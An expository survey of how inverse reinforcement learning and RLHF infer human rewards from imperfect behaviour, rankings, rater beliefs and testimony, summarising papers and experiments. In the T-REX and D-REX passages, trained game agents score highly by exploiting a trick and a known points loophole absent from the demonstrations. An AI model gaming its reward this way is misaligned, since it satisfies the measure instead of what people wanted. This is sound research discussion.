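In a simulation by Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last. A rational agent would do it on the first day or never. One learner assumes that she chooses optimally apart from random noise. After she has waited six days, it infers with very high confidence that finishing is worth less to her than the effort. When she does the work, its estimate returns almost to where it began, because it now attributes her behavior on all nine days to heavy noise rather than procrastination. A second learner, which allows for hyperbolic discounting, never becomes confident that the task isn't worth the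 effort to her.

Bob, a long-term smoker, is a harder case. He would keep smoking even if a treatment existed that worked for everyone. He may be in denial about the effects on his health, or he may think he would start again whatever happened. Steinhardt and Evans argue that he does not necessarily value smoking, and that an AI system helping him should not offer him cigarettes at random moments. But the theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour accurately in a wide range of hypothetical situations, so they conclude that standard IRL would get his values wrong even with data from infinitely many randomly chosen situations.

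One could answer that a man who smokes in all these situations does value smoking. Steinhardt and Evans rely on what people know about addiction, which they think is hard to state as a formal assumption. This knowledge is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and a learner without it has no basis for reaching Steinhardt and Evans's conclusion about Bob.

Even a learner that considers roughly the right explanation may reject it. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. The theory that he enjoys boring tasks correctly predicts what he does on 99 days. The theory that he wants the goal predicts all 100 if every detail is right, but may predict only 98 if a few details are wrong. A learner that keeps the better predictor then concludes that he enjoys boring tasks, and expects him to continue the task even when a shortcut to the goal appears.

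### A small error in the model and a large one in the reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* whether a nearly correct model of a person leads to a nearly correct reward. They measure the model's error as the relative entropy between the person's real choice probabilities and the model's, and the reward's error as the squared distance between the true reward weights θ\* and the inferred weights θ̃.

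The first result is that, when actions can vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the model of human behavior can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For any record of choices and any model, there is a person whose behavior is as close to the model as one likes but whose reward is far from the inferred one, even though each recorded action is the one that person was most likely to take.

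In the paper's example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1. She wants a low number if θ is near 0 and a high one if θ is near 1. The learner sees her pick 1 and infers that θ is about 1. But suppose that when θ is below 0.001, she overrates the numbers in a tiny interval around 1 by a factor of a billion. If the interval is narrow enough, her behaviour hardly differs from what the model predicts, yet θ can be close to 0 when she picks 1.

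According to the theorem, the squared error is more than half the largest possible squared distance between two rewards. This is slightly too strong, because an estimate in the middle of the range can have a squared error of only a quarter of that maximum. The error is still large.

Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because the person's quirk has to occur at exactly the recorded actions. The interval also has very little total probability, so she would hardly ever pick a number in it. The learner goes wrong because its record is unrepresentative, and in this example a longer record would correct the error.

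### When the error stays bounded

The second result of Hong and colleagues is more encouraging. They assume that a single reward best fits the person's choices and that policies are strongly log-concave in θ, meaning that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. Under these assumptions, the squared error in the reward is at most 2D/c on average, where D is the relative entropy between the person and the model under the true reward.

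With unlimited data, the bound follows from two inequalities. Let ℓ(θ) be the average log-probability that the model gives to her choices if her reward is θ. Then

(c/2) × |θ̃ − θ\*|² ≤ ℓ(θ̃) − ℓ(θ\*) ≤ D.

The first holds because the learner picks the θ̃ that maximizes ℓ, and ℓ falls from its peak at least as fast as a parabola with curvature c. The second holds because no model predicts her choices better on average than the process that produced them, and the model under θ\* predicts them worse than that process by exactly D. This argument only requires the learner's model to be log-concave, although Hong and colleagues assume log-concavity of the person too.

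Suppose the fast road saves a commuter 11 minutes and β is 0.2, so the model predicts that she will take it 90 per cent of the time. Out of habit, she takes it only 80 per cent of the time. The learner infers a saving of 6.9 minutes, which is 4.1 minutes too low. D is 0.044, and if the learner is restricted to rewards under which she would take each road at least 10 per cent of the time, the bound on the error is 5.0 minutes. Also allowing rewards under which she would take one road 99.9 per cent of the time makes c much smaller and raises the bound to 47 minutes.

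Hong and colleagues explain log-concavity by saying that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate will never make her prefer vanilla. They found that even a simple 3 × 3 grid can violate this condition. In the centre square, going up is optimal when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

They also bound D itself for two common biases, false beliefs about what actions do and a discount factor that is too low. For false beliefs, the bound is the error in the believed probabilities multiplied by 2kR/(1 − γ)², where k is the number of actions and R is the largest reward. In their grid worlds, with five actions, a largest reward of 3 and γ at 0.98, the multiplier is 75,000. An error of 0.01 in the probabilities then allows a D of up to 750, so the guarantee has almost no practical value there.

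### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate assume unlimited data and ask whether the learner infers a reward with the same optimal policies as the true reward or, more strictly, one that ranks all policies in the same order.

| Learner's model | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect agent | None | None |
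| Boltzmann | Any, if the best actions remain the most probable | A wrong β |
| Soft Boltzmann | Some, with no simple description | A wrong noise level |

The Boltzmann model tolerates many kinds of error because, with unlimited data, it recovers the action people choose most often in each situation. Random lapses therefore don't mislead it, even though its formula for them is wrong. But the guarantee holds if and only if the best action is the most frequent one in every situation, so it fails if habit or a false belief can make a bad action the most frequent in even one.

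A wrong β does not harm the ranking here because the learner has unlimited data. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β did considerable damage in simulations where the learner had only a few pieces of feedback.

None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that even when these are nearly right, the inferred ranking of policies need not be. Skalse and Abate had previously presumed that it would be. The paper measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies alike, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. If the learner's discount factor is wrong by any amount, the learner cannot guarantee that the distance between its inferred reward and the true one is below 0.5.

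A small error in the assumed discount factor γ can distort the inferred reward when large rewards nearly cancel over time. Suppose an evening of smoking is worth 90 to someone tonight and −100 tomorrow, and chewing gum instead is worth 0.5. If γ is 0.9, the total value of smoking is 0, so she should chew gum. If γ is 0.89, the total is 1, so she smokes. A learner that assumes 0.9 must fit her choice to smoke by adding a reward for smoking that she doesn't have.

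Wrong transition probabilities have a similar effect. If a bus is equally likely to take a woman to the museum, worth 10,000 to her, or the beach, worth −9,990, the ride is worth 5. If the beach becomes one percentage point more likely, the ride is worth about −195.

Skalse and Abate also prove that, for any model whose predictions change smoothly with the reward, including both Boltzmann models, a tiny error in the predicted behaviour can produce a distance arbitrarily close to 1. This is because someone who is nearly indifferent behaves almost the same whichever option she slightly prefers. If the fast road saves a commuter one second, she takes it 50.08 per cent of the time, and if it takes one second longer, she takes it 49.92 per cent of the time. An error of a fifth of a percentage point in the model can therefore reverse the preference inferred from her choices.

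### What separates the optimists from the pessimists

| | Bound of Hong and colleagues | Results of Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between rewards | How far apart their weights are | How differently they rank policies |
| Rewards that fit the data best | Exactly one | Usually many |
| Rewards considered | Those with log-concave policies | Any, unless the researcher restricts them |
| Kind of result | An average over records | A guarantee for the worst case |

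Skalse and Abate object to measuring the distance between rewards by their weights. Doubling every reward changes the weights a lot without changing any preference, while a very small reward is close to its negative even though the two lead to opposite behaviour. They also criticise log-concavity as an opaque condition that Hong and colleagues leave mostly unexamined.

Their own measure has the opposite weakness. It rescales every reward to the same size, so it ignores how much is at stake. It counts the commuter's preference about one second as completely wrong, though following it would lose her only a second. The results on discounting are more worrying, since many real choices have large benefits now and large harms later.

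Restricting the reward can remove some of these failures. Skalse and Abate point out that if only a single transition carries any reward, a wrong discount factor is harmless because it doesn't affect which policies are optimal. But the researcher has to know that the true reward has this form. The optimistic assumptions are fairly plausible when a person could care about only a few known things, but the worst cases are harder to rule out for human values in general.

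### Experiments with biased demonstrators

Hong and colleagues tested their bound on three 8 × 4 grids. Reaching the goal was worth 3, stopping at a nearer waypoint was worth 1, and lava was worth 0. Three in ten moves went in the wrong direction. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated this risk and headed for the goal too readily, while others discounted the future too much and preferred the waypoint. The learning algorithm inferred the goal's value using a model in which all demonstrators were noisily optimal.

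With both biases, the error in the reward grew at most in proportion to the error in the model. But the learner chose among 64 values between 1 and 4, so it could overestimate the goal by at most 1 and underestimate it by at most 2. An experiment with these limits can't show whether a small error in the model would lead to a catastrophic error in the reward.

Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, where the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad. Some simulated pilots misjudged the power of their engines, and others had not finished learning to fly. The team then recorded 10 people playing and trained a policy to imitate them. These players tended not to allow properly for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-center.

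The learner modelled these players as a mixture of a near-optimal pilot and the imitation policy. The inferred position improved steadily as the imitation policy's share rose. This is encouraging, but raising that share moves the model straight towards the policy that produced the data. Researchers who improve a model by adding one bias at a time can't move it so directly, and could correct one error while leaving another that had partly cancelled it.

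Chan, Critch and Dragan found in *Human irrationality* that some biased agents reveal more than rational ones, but that a wrong model of the bias misleads the learner. A small example shows how both can happen. A person can walk one step to a reward of unknown size x, between 0 and 10, or three steps to a reward of 10. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, she should take the near reward only if x is above 8.1. With γ at 0.5, she takes it whenever x is above 2.5.

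Suppose the value of the near reward, x, is 4. A patient person walks to the far reward, and the learner infers that x is below 8.1. An impatient person takes the near reward, and a learner that knows her discount factor infers that x is above 2.5, which rules out slightly more of the range than the patient person's choice did. If all values of x were equally likely at first, and a discount factor of 0.9 is the right standard for judging her, the probability that she made a mistake is 0.75. A learner that wrongly assumes she is patient infers that x is above 8.1, which excludes the true value, and puts the probability of a mistake at zero.

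### Choices that look mistaken because the record is incomplete

Missing data can also make a person's correct choices look like mistakes. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) imagine doctors who give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and treatment B to the rest. If the record omits blood pressure, ordinary IRL may infer that B is better and that the doctors err a quarter of the time. A machine that acted on this reward would give everyone B, which is the wrong treatment for the patients with low blood pressure.

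Benac and colleagues assume the opposite, that the doctors are experts, and ask how much information would have to be missing for their choices to be near-optimal. Their method first infers one shared reward from the recorded data and freezes it. It then adjusts that reward separately for each trajectory to fit the actions, with a penalty on the size of the adjustments. The total size of the adjustments indicates how much information may be missing.

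Tests of the method used simulated navigation, where a hidden fact determined which way the agent turned, and hospital records of patients treated for low blood pressure in intensive care. In the table, accuracy is the share of actions that the method matches. For navigation, it counts only actions taken where the hidden fact matters.

| Test | Accuracy of ordinary IRL | Accuracy with adjustments | Size of adjustments |
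|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one turn | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two turns, one hidden fact | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two turns, two hidden facts | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Intensive care, all recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care, time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care, time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The adjustments were larger when more relevant information was hidden. In a cancer simulator, their size also rose from 0.54 to 1.65 as the researchers hid more features.

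The gains in accuracy are less informative, because the method fits each trajectory's adjustments to the same actions used to measure accuracy. The hospital results also can't show that the doctors had good reasons, because the method assumes they did, just as ordinary IRL assumes that the record is complete. Even with every recorded feature included, the adjustments had a size of 5.63. Unrecorded bedside observations could account for this, but so could differences in the doctors' habits.

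### What raters believe about the system they are judging

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) infers a reward from people's comparisons between clips of a system's behaviour, and trains the system to maximise that reward. The standard version applies the same two-option Boltzmann model as DPO to the total reward in each clip, and so assumes that raters judge only what the clips show. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) propose that raters also consider what the system would probably do next. Their model replaces the reward in each clip with the advantage of the clip's actions, which is how much better those actions are than what the rater expects the system to do, assuming the system behaves as the rater expects afterwards.

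One of their examples has a safe action that earns 0 and a risky one that leads to a further choice, where the system either wins 10 or loses 10. The clips of the two actions both end before that choice, so neither shows any reward. A rater who thinks the system will win 80 per cent of the time values the risky action at 6 and prefers it. A learner that uses the standard model can explain this preference only by inferring a reward for the risky action itself. If the trained system wins only 30 per cent of the time, the risky action loses 4 on average.

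Dandekar and colleagues simulated the effect on a 7 × 7 grid with a goal worth 200 and cliffs worth −200. The system moved at random some fraction of the time, and simulated raters compared its behavior using their own estimate of that fraction. When the system never moved at random, comparisons from raters who knew this led to an average return of 7.92, against 3.47 for raters who assumed a fraction of one half. When the true fraction was one half, the average return was −7.36 for raters who knew it and −8.45 for raters who assumed the system never moved at random. Correct beliefs gave the best result in three of four cases. The exception was a true fraction of 0.1, where raters who assumed no random moves got 3.11 and raters who knew the fraction got 1.47.

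They also tested whether beliefs affect real raters' choices. Before comparing 15 pairs of clips from a driving simulator, some participants watched the car drive well, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. Each pair showed a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. After exclusions, each group had 46 people. Those who saw the crash chose cautious driving more often than those who saw good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis also used only answers given with extreme confidence.

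After the crash video, participants wrote less favourably about the car's abilities, which fits a change in their beliefs. But the video may also have made them care more about safety while they answered, which would be a change in their reward. Either change would lead to more votes for the cautious car.

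## Evidence that can separate a mistake from a preference

In the 2015 discussion, Christiano asked Cannell whether he knew of any inverse learner that significantly beat the modal human policy, which always makes the person's most frequent choice. Christiano thought that most or all published methods would reproduce that policy exactly, given unlimited data and a rich enough description of each situation. Cannell didn't name one, but he pointed to an Atari experiment that he expected an inverse learner to pass.

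### The Atari test

DeepMind had already trained an agent to play Atari games with the score as its reward. Cannell proposed hiding the score, inferring a reward from recordings of expert players, and training the same agent on the inferred reward. A second agent would copy the experts. He expected the second agent to learn the experts' errors and stop improving at about their level, while the first would recover something close to the score and play nearly as well as DeepMind's original. In a variation, the experts would also obey a rule, such as not killing other characters, and the agent would have to learn the rule along with the score.

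Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, tried something close to this, although they used an agent trained on the game score as the expert instead of a person. They adapted AIRL to screen images. On Atari games, the basic version never did better than random play. A more stable version scored some points in Enduro, a racing game, where it learned to accelerate and stay on the road but not to avoid other cars. The expert scored far more, over 400 points. Tucker and colleagues wrote that no IRL algorithm had reached human level on Atari, at a time when ordinary reinforcement learning outperformed people on 70 per cent of the games.

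These failures had little to do with telling mistakes from preferences. An Atari screen gives the learner 28,224 numbers to interpret, and training a reward and a policy against each other on input this large is often unstable.

Researchers got better results by adding comparisons to demonstrations. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) first trained agents to imitate human experts, then collected up to 6,800 comparisons between clips of the agents' play, each under two seconds long. The agents did better than pure imitation in most of the nine games and beat the demonstrator in two. In Private Eye, the comparisons made the agents perform much worse unless the learner also used the demonstrations as examples of good play. A program that read the score made most of the comparisons, so those contained none of the errors people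 make when they judge.

### Ranked demonstrations

A ranking adds a judgement about which of the demonstrator's attempts went better. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method called T-REX that looks for a reward function to explain the ranking instead of the actions. If J(i) is the total inferred reward in recording i, the method assumes that

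P(a judge ranks j above i) = exp(J(j)) / (exp(J(i)) + exp(J(j))).

T-REX uses the same two-option Boltzmann model as DPO. It fits a neural network to many pairs of short excerpts, labelling each excerpt by the rank of the recording it came from. It then trains an agent on the inferred reward.

A ranking of recordings can rule out rewards that no amount of behaviour can rule out. A reward of 0 everywhere gives all recordings the same total, so it can't explain why one is better than another. Christiano's contrived reward, which gives 1 for each action that matches the prediction, has the same problem with any two recordings of equal length by the same person. The reversed reward −R reverses the ranking.

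A ranking can also help show whether the commuter takes the slow road in the rain because she likes it or because she has a false belief about floods. Suppose a diversion forces her onto the fast road one rainy morning, and she arrives in 20 minutes. If she ranks that morning above her usual rainy drives, she probably wants to save time. But if she has never taken the fast road in the rain, her ranking can't include this comparison.

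Brown and colleagues tested T-REX mainly on recordings of partly trained agents, which they could rank by score. The table also includes a later method, D-REX, that makes its own rankings.

| Method and demonstrator | Source of the ranking | Games in which the trained agent beat the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| T-REX, partly trained agents | Game score | 7 of 8 |
| T-REX, novice human players | Game score | 3 of 5 |
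| T-REX, partly trained agents | Human judges | 5 of 8 |
| D-REX, partly trained agents | Added noise | 6 of 7 |

In the rows that use the game score or added noise, the agent had to beat the best single demonstration. In Enduro, T-REX scored 587 after being trained on demonstrations that scored at most 84. The main results for both methods use the best of three training runs, which somewhat overstates their typical performance.

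A high game score is also weak evidence that the inferred reward is right. In Q\*bert, T-REX scored 32,346 by repeating a trick that appeared in none of the recordings, while the best demonstration scored 800. Yet its inferred reward matched the game's score poorly. In Pong, it beat the demonstrations even though its inferred reward favoured long games without a clear winner.

Ranking assumes that people judge better than they act. That is often plausible, since a weak chess player can tell a win from a loss, but people also misjudge. When Brown and colleagues asked online workers to compare recordings, the majority answers agreed with the game score on only 63 to 88 per cent of pairs, depending on the game. In a simulated robot task, T-REX tolerated about 15 per cent of pairs being wrongly ordered when the errors were random. It cannot correct for judges who consistently prefer the worse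 recording for the same reason, because a reward can fit their mistake as easily as it can fit a driver's habit.

### Rankings made without a judge

People can take many hours to rank demonstrations. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced D-REX, which produces the ranking automatically. D-REX trains a policy to copy the demonstrator, then records it acting with random actions mixed in at several rates. It ranks recordings with fewer random actions higher and gives the ranking to T-REX. The resulting agent beat the best demonstration in six of seven Atari games and both simulated robot tasks. It failed in Pong, where it averaged −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14. In Q\*bert, it exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

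This result comes closer than the others to passing Cannell's test, because the learner receives only unranked demonstrations. The extra information is an assumption that the demonstrator does better than chance and that more noise makes the play worse. With this assumption, the learner can infer that a clumsy player is trying to survive, because noise makes the player die sooner.

The same assumption can turn a habit into a preference. Suppose a commuter wants to save time and takes the fast road from Monday to Thursday, but takes the slow road every Friday out of habit. If D-REX replaces a fraction ε of her choices with coin tosses, her expected number of correct choices falls from 4 a week to 4 − 1.5ε. Noise makes her worse overall, as the method assumes, but it also makes slow Fridays rarer. When ε is 1, she takes the slow road on only half of Fridays on average. D-REX will therefore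 learn to reward slow Fridays if the reward can depend on both the day and the road. If the reward can depend only on minutes, D-REX will learn to reward short drives and will treat her slow Fridays as mistakes.

Brown and colleagues also prove when an agent trained on an inferred reward must beat the demonstrator. Let e be the largest error in the inferred reward in any situation, and let d be the largest difference between the feature totals of the agent and those of an optimal policy. With reward weights scaled so that their sizes add up to at most 1, the agent is certain to do better if

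the demonstrator's shortfall from the optimum > d + 2e/(1 − γ).

With γ at 0.99 and a reward error of 0.01, the last term is 2, so even a small error matters unless the demonstrator falls well short of optimal. Checking the condition requires the true reward, which nobody has for a human demonstrator.

Later papers question how widely D-REX applies. *SPLASH!* (2025), which builds on D-REX for long adversarial tasks, points out that different sections of a long task are hard to compare. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) argues that noise may not steadily worsen performance in complex domains, and that D-REX assumes all the demonstrations reflect the same level of skill. Its method instead estimates how expertise varies within the data.

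### Tasks where the reward is known

If the learner is also told what the person wants in some tasks, it can use those tasks to work out how the person errs. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. She may have underestimated the work, or she may enjoy writing through the night. If she has also missed deadlines on tasks where the learner knows she only wanted to finish in time, it can attribute those misses to how she plans. It can then assume she plans the same way when it infers what she wanted when writing the paper.

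The known rewards let the learner tell a mistake from a preference, because it can no longer explain a bad choice by changing the reward. They also rule out the reversed pair, since the planner must now produce her behaviour from a reward whose sign is known. The method assumes that she plans the same way whether or not the learner knows the task's reward. Shah and colleagues call that a strong assumption, because people may use different rules of thumb, and so have different biases, on different tasks.

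Their planner is a neural network that does approximate planning. One version of the method trains this network on 7,000 policies with known rewards, then infers the rewards behind 1,000 others. The other version is given none of the demonstrator's rewards and assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It trains the network on simulated optimal agents, uses it to initially estimate the demonstrator's rewards, and then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

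The demonstrators were simulated agents on 14 × 14 grids. They included an optimal agent, a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted agent, and two agents that were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each of these six also had a noisy version that followed the Boltzmann model. Each score below is the share of the available true reward that an optimal agent collects if it plans with the inferred reward.

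| How the learner models the demonstrator | Six without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network trained to follow the Boltzmann model | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network trained on known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network started near optimal, then adjusted | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planning calculation, not learned | 96% | 48% | 72% |

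Learning the planner did better on average than assuming either standard model, but for the six demonstrators without noise it did no better than assuming they were optimal. The gains were clearest for noisy hyperbolic discounters, where the network trained on known rewards scored about 98 to 99 per cent, compared with 75 to 77 per cent for the network that assumed Boltzmann noise.

Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from using an approximate planner was much larger than these gains. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planner scored 98.1 per cent, compared with 86.9 for the network trained on known rewards and 88.5 for the one that started near optimal. The exact planner also did better than both networks for every biased demonstrator without noise, even though it didn't model their biases. But it did very badly with most of the noisy demonstrators, so the conclusion holds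 only when there is little noise.

Removing the near-optimal start gave the most revealing result. For an optimal demonstrator, the share of actions the network predicted correctly on new grids rose from 64 to 72 per cent, but planning with its inferred reward collected only 2.6 per cent of the available reward, down from 88.5 per cent. The experiment reproduced the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described. Without the normative assumption that the demonstrator is near optimal, the learner predicted behaviour better but inferred almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted.

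Ghosal and colleagues later used known rewards to fit only β. This is easier than learning a whole planner, but β can't represent a false belief or a habit.

### Several people with different faults

A learner may have no perfect demonstrator but know roughly how imperfect each one is. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, turn this knowledge into a limit on the reward. For each demonstrator k, someone declares a bound εₖ on how far that person's behaviour falls short of the best possible. The learner keeps a reward function R only if, for every demonstrator,

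(the best expected reward under R) − (demonstrator k's expected reward under R) ≤ εₖ.

The result is a set of rewards rather than a single estimate, and the method needs no formula for how people err.

With one demonstrator, the set always includes the contrived reward, because the demonstrator makes no mistakes under it and so is within any bound. A second person with different faults can remove it. Suppose two commuters want only to save time, and the slow road takes ten minutes longer. One wrongly takes it in the rain and the other in fog, each on one morning in ten and never on the same mornings. Each loses one minute a morning on average.

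Another possible reward makes the slow road ten minutes better in the rain. Under this reward, the first commuter makes no mistakes. But the second takes the fast road in the rain, so she now loses two minutes on average, one in the fog and one in the rain. The learner rejects this reward if her declared bound is one minute, but keeps it if the bound is two. The extra evidence is that the two women want the same thing, err in different ways and lose no more than their declared bounds.

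Kim and colleagues assume that the declared bounds are correct, so that they never exclude the true reward. Adding a demonstrator can then only shrink the set or leave it unchanged. To measure the remaining error, they take the most that truly optimal behaviour could lose under any reward still in the set. They prove two limits on it:

- It is at most the distance between optimal behaviour and some mixture of the demonstrators' behaviour, plus the same mixture of their bounds.
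- It can also be small when nobody is close to optimal, provided that every seriously wrong reward would push some demonstrator past a nearly exact bound. This is how the second commuter excludes the reward for slow drives in the rain.

Neither result identifies a single reward. A constant reward, for example, always stays in the set. To choose among the remaining rewards, the method picks the one that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline policy known or assumed to be much worse, such as random action. This is another normative assumption, although a fairly safe one in most tasks.

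In one experiment, simulated demonstrators crossed a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that could serve as shortcuts, and each demonstrator knew how to use only one. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the loss from acting optimally under the inferred reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum-entropy IRL, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because nearly all the data showed demonstrators passing each portal without using it.

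A second experiment used a small language model and five simulated demonstrators, each able to use one of five arithmetic tools. The method ranked the correct response above a nearly correct one 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with all five. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

Both experiments gave the demonstrators different gaps in their knowledge, which suits the method. If everyone in town wrongly believes that the fast road floods, all their driving in the rain is consistent with a preference for the slow road. Setting the bounds is also a problem, since judging how far a person falls short requires some idea of what the person wants. When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. That works only if the validation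 score measures something other than how well the learner predicts the same people's choices.

### What people say about their choices

A learner could also ask the commuter about her choice. Suppose she says after a slow drive in the rain that she wishes she had taken the fast road. Suppose also that she would say this after 60 per cent of such drives if she wants to save time, but after only 10 per cent if she enjoys the slow road, perhaps to apologise for being late. Her remark then favours the wish to save time by 6 to 1, although her driving favours neither explanation.

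Those two percentages are an error model for testimony. If the learner assumes that she always means what she says, a single polite apology will lead it to rule out that she enjoys the drive. If it treats every remark as independent, it will count two apologies to the same manager as 36-to-1 evidence, even though the second may add almost nothing. She may also regret a decision that was right given what she knew, for example if bad luck led to an accident on the fast road.

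A person's corrections can repeat her original mistake. If her self-driving car takes the fast road in the rain, she will tell it to take another road whether she wrongly believes the fast road floods or just likes the other road better. Asking her whether the fast road floods is more useful, because her answer would differ in the two cases. Even then, she may invent a reason for a habit she has never thought about.

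*Robots That Know What to Ask* applies this idea to robots that learn from demonstrations. A person showing a robot how to carry coffee across a table may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the distance doesn't matter to her or whether she wasn't paying attention to it. In the model, each feature i has a weight θᵢ for how much she cares about it and a reliability βᵢ for how consistently her demonstrations reflect it:

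P(trajectory) ∝ exp(the sum, over all features i, of βᵢ × θᵢ × the amount of feature i).

Only the product of βᵢ and θᵢ affects her behaviour, so indifference (θᵢ near 0) and inattention (βᵢ near 0) look the same. More demonstrations of the same kind can't separate them.

The method identifies features that vary a lot between demonstrations, judging the variation against simulated robots that pursue each feature and others that ignore it. It then shows the person a message such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and requests new demonstrations that take the uncertain features into account. If she now attends to feature i, βᵢ is no longer near 0 and her behaviour reveals θᵢ. In tests with a simulated arm and with people teaching a real one, these targeted requests led to more informative demonstrations than giving no guidance.

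Asking the question can also change how the person responds. Someone who doesn't care about the laptop may keep the cup well away from it because the robot has just mentioned it. The learner would then infer a preference the person doesn't have, unless its error model allows for people trying to do what they think the robot expects.

Asking about every feature would exhaust people, so the method uses a language model to estimate which ones a person is likely to care about in the task. These estimates serve as a prior and supply some of the everyday knowledge about what people want that behaviour alone can't provide. The language model influences what the robot asks, while the person's demonstrations still determine the weights. Because the language model gives an unusual wish a low prior probability, the robot is less likely to ask about it and more likely to take an inattentive demonstration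 as a sign that the person doesn't care.
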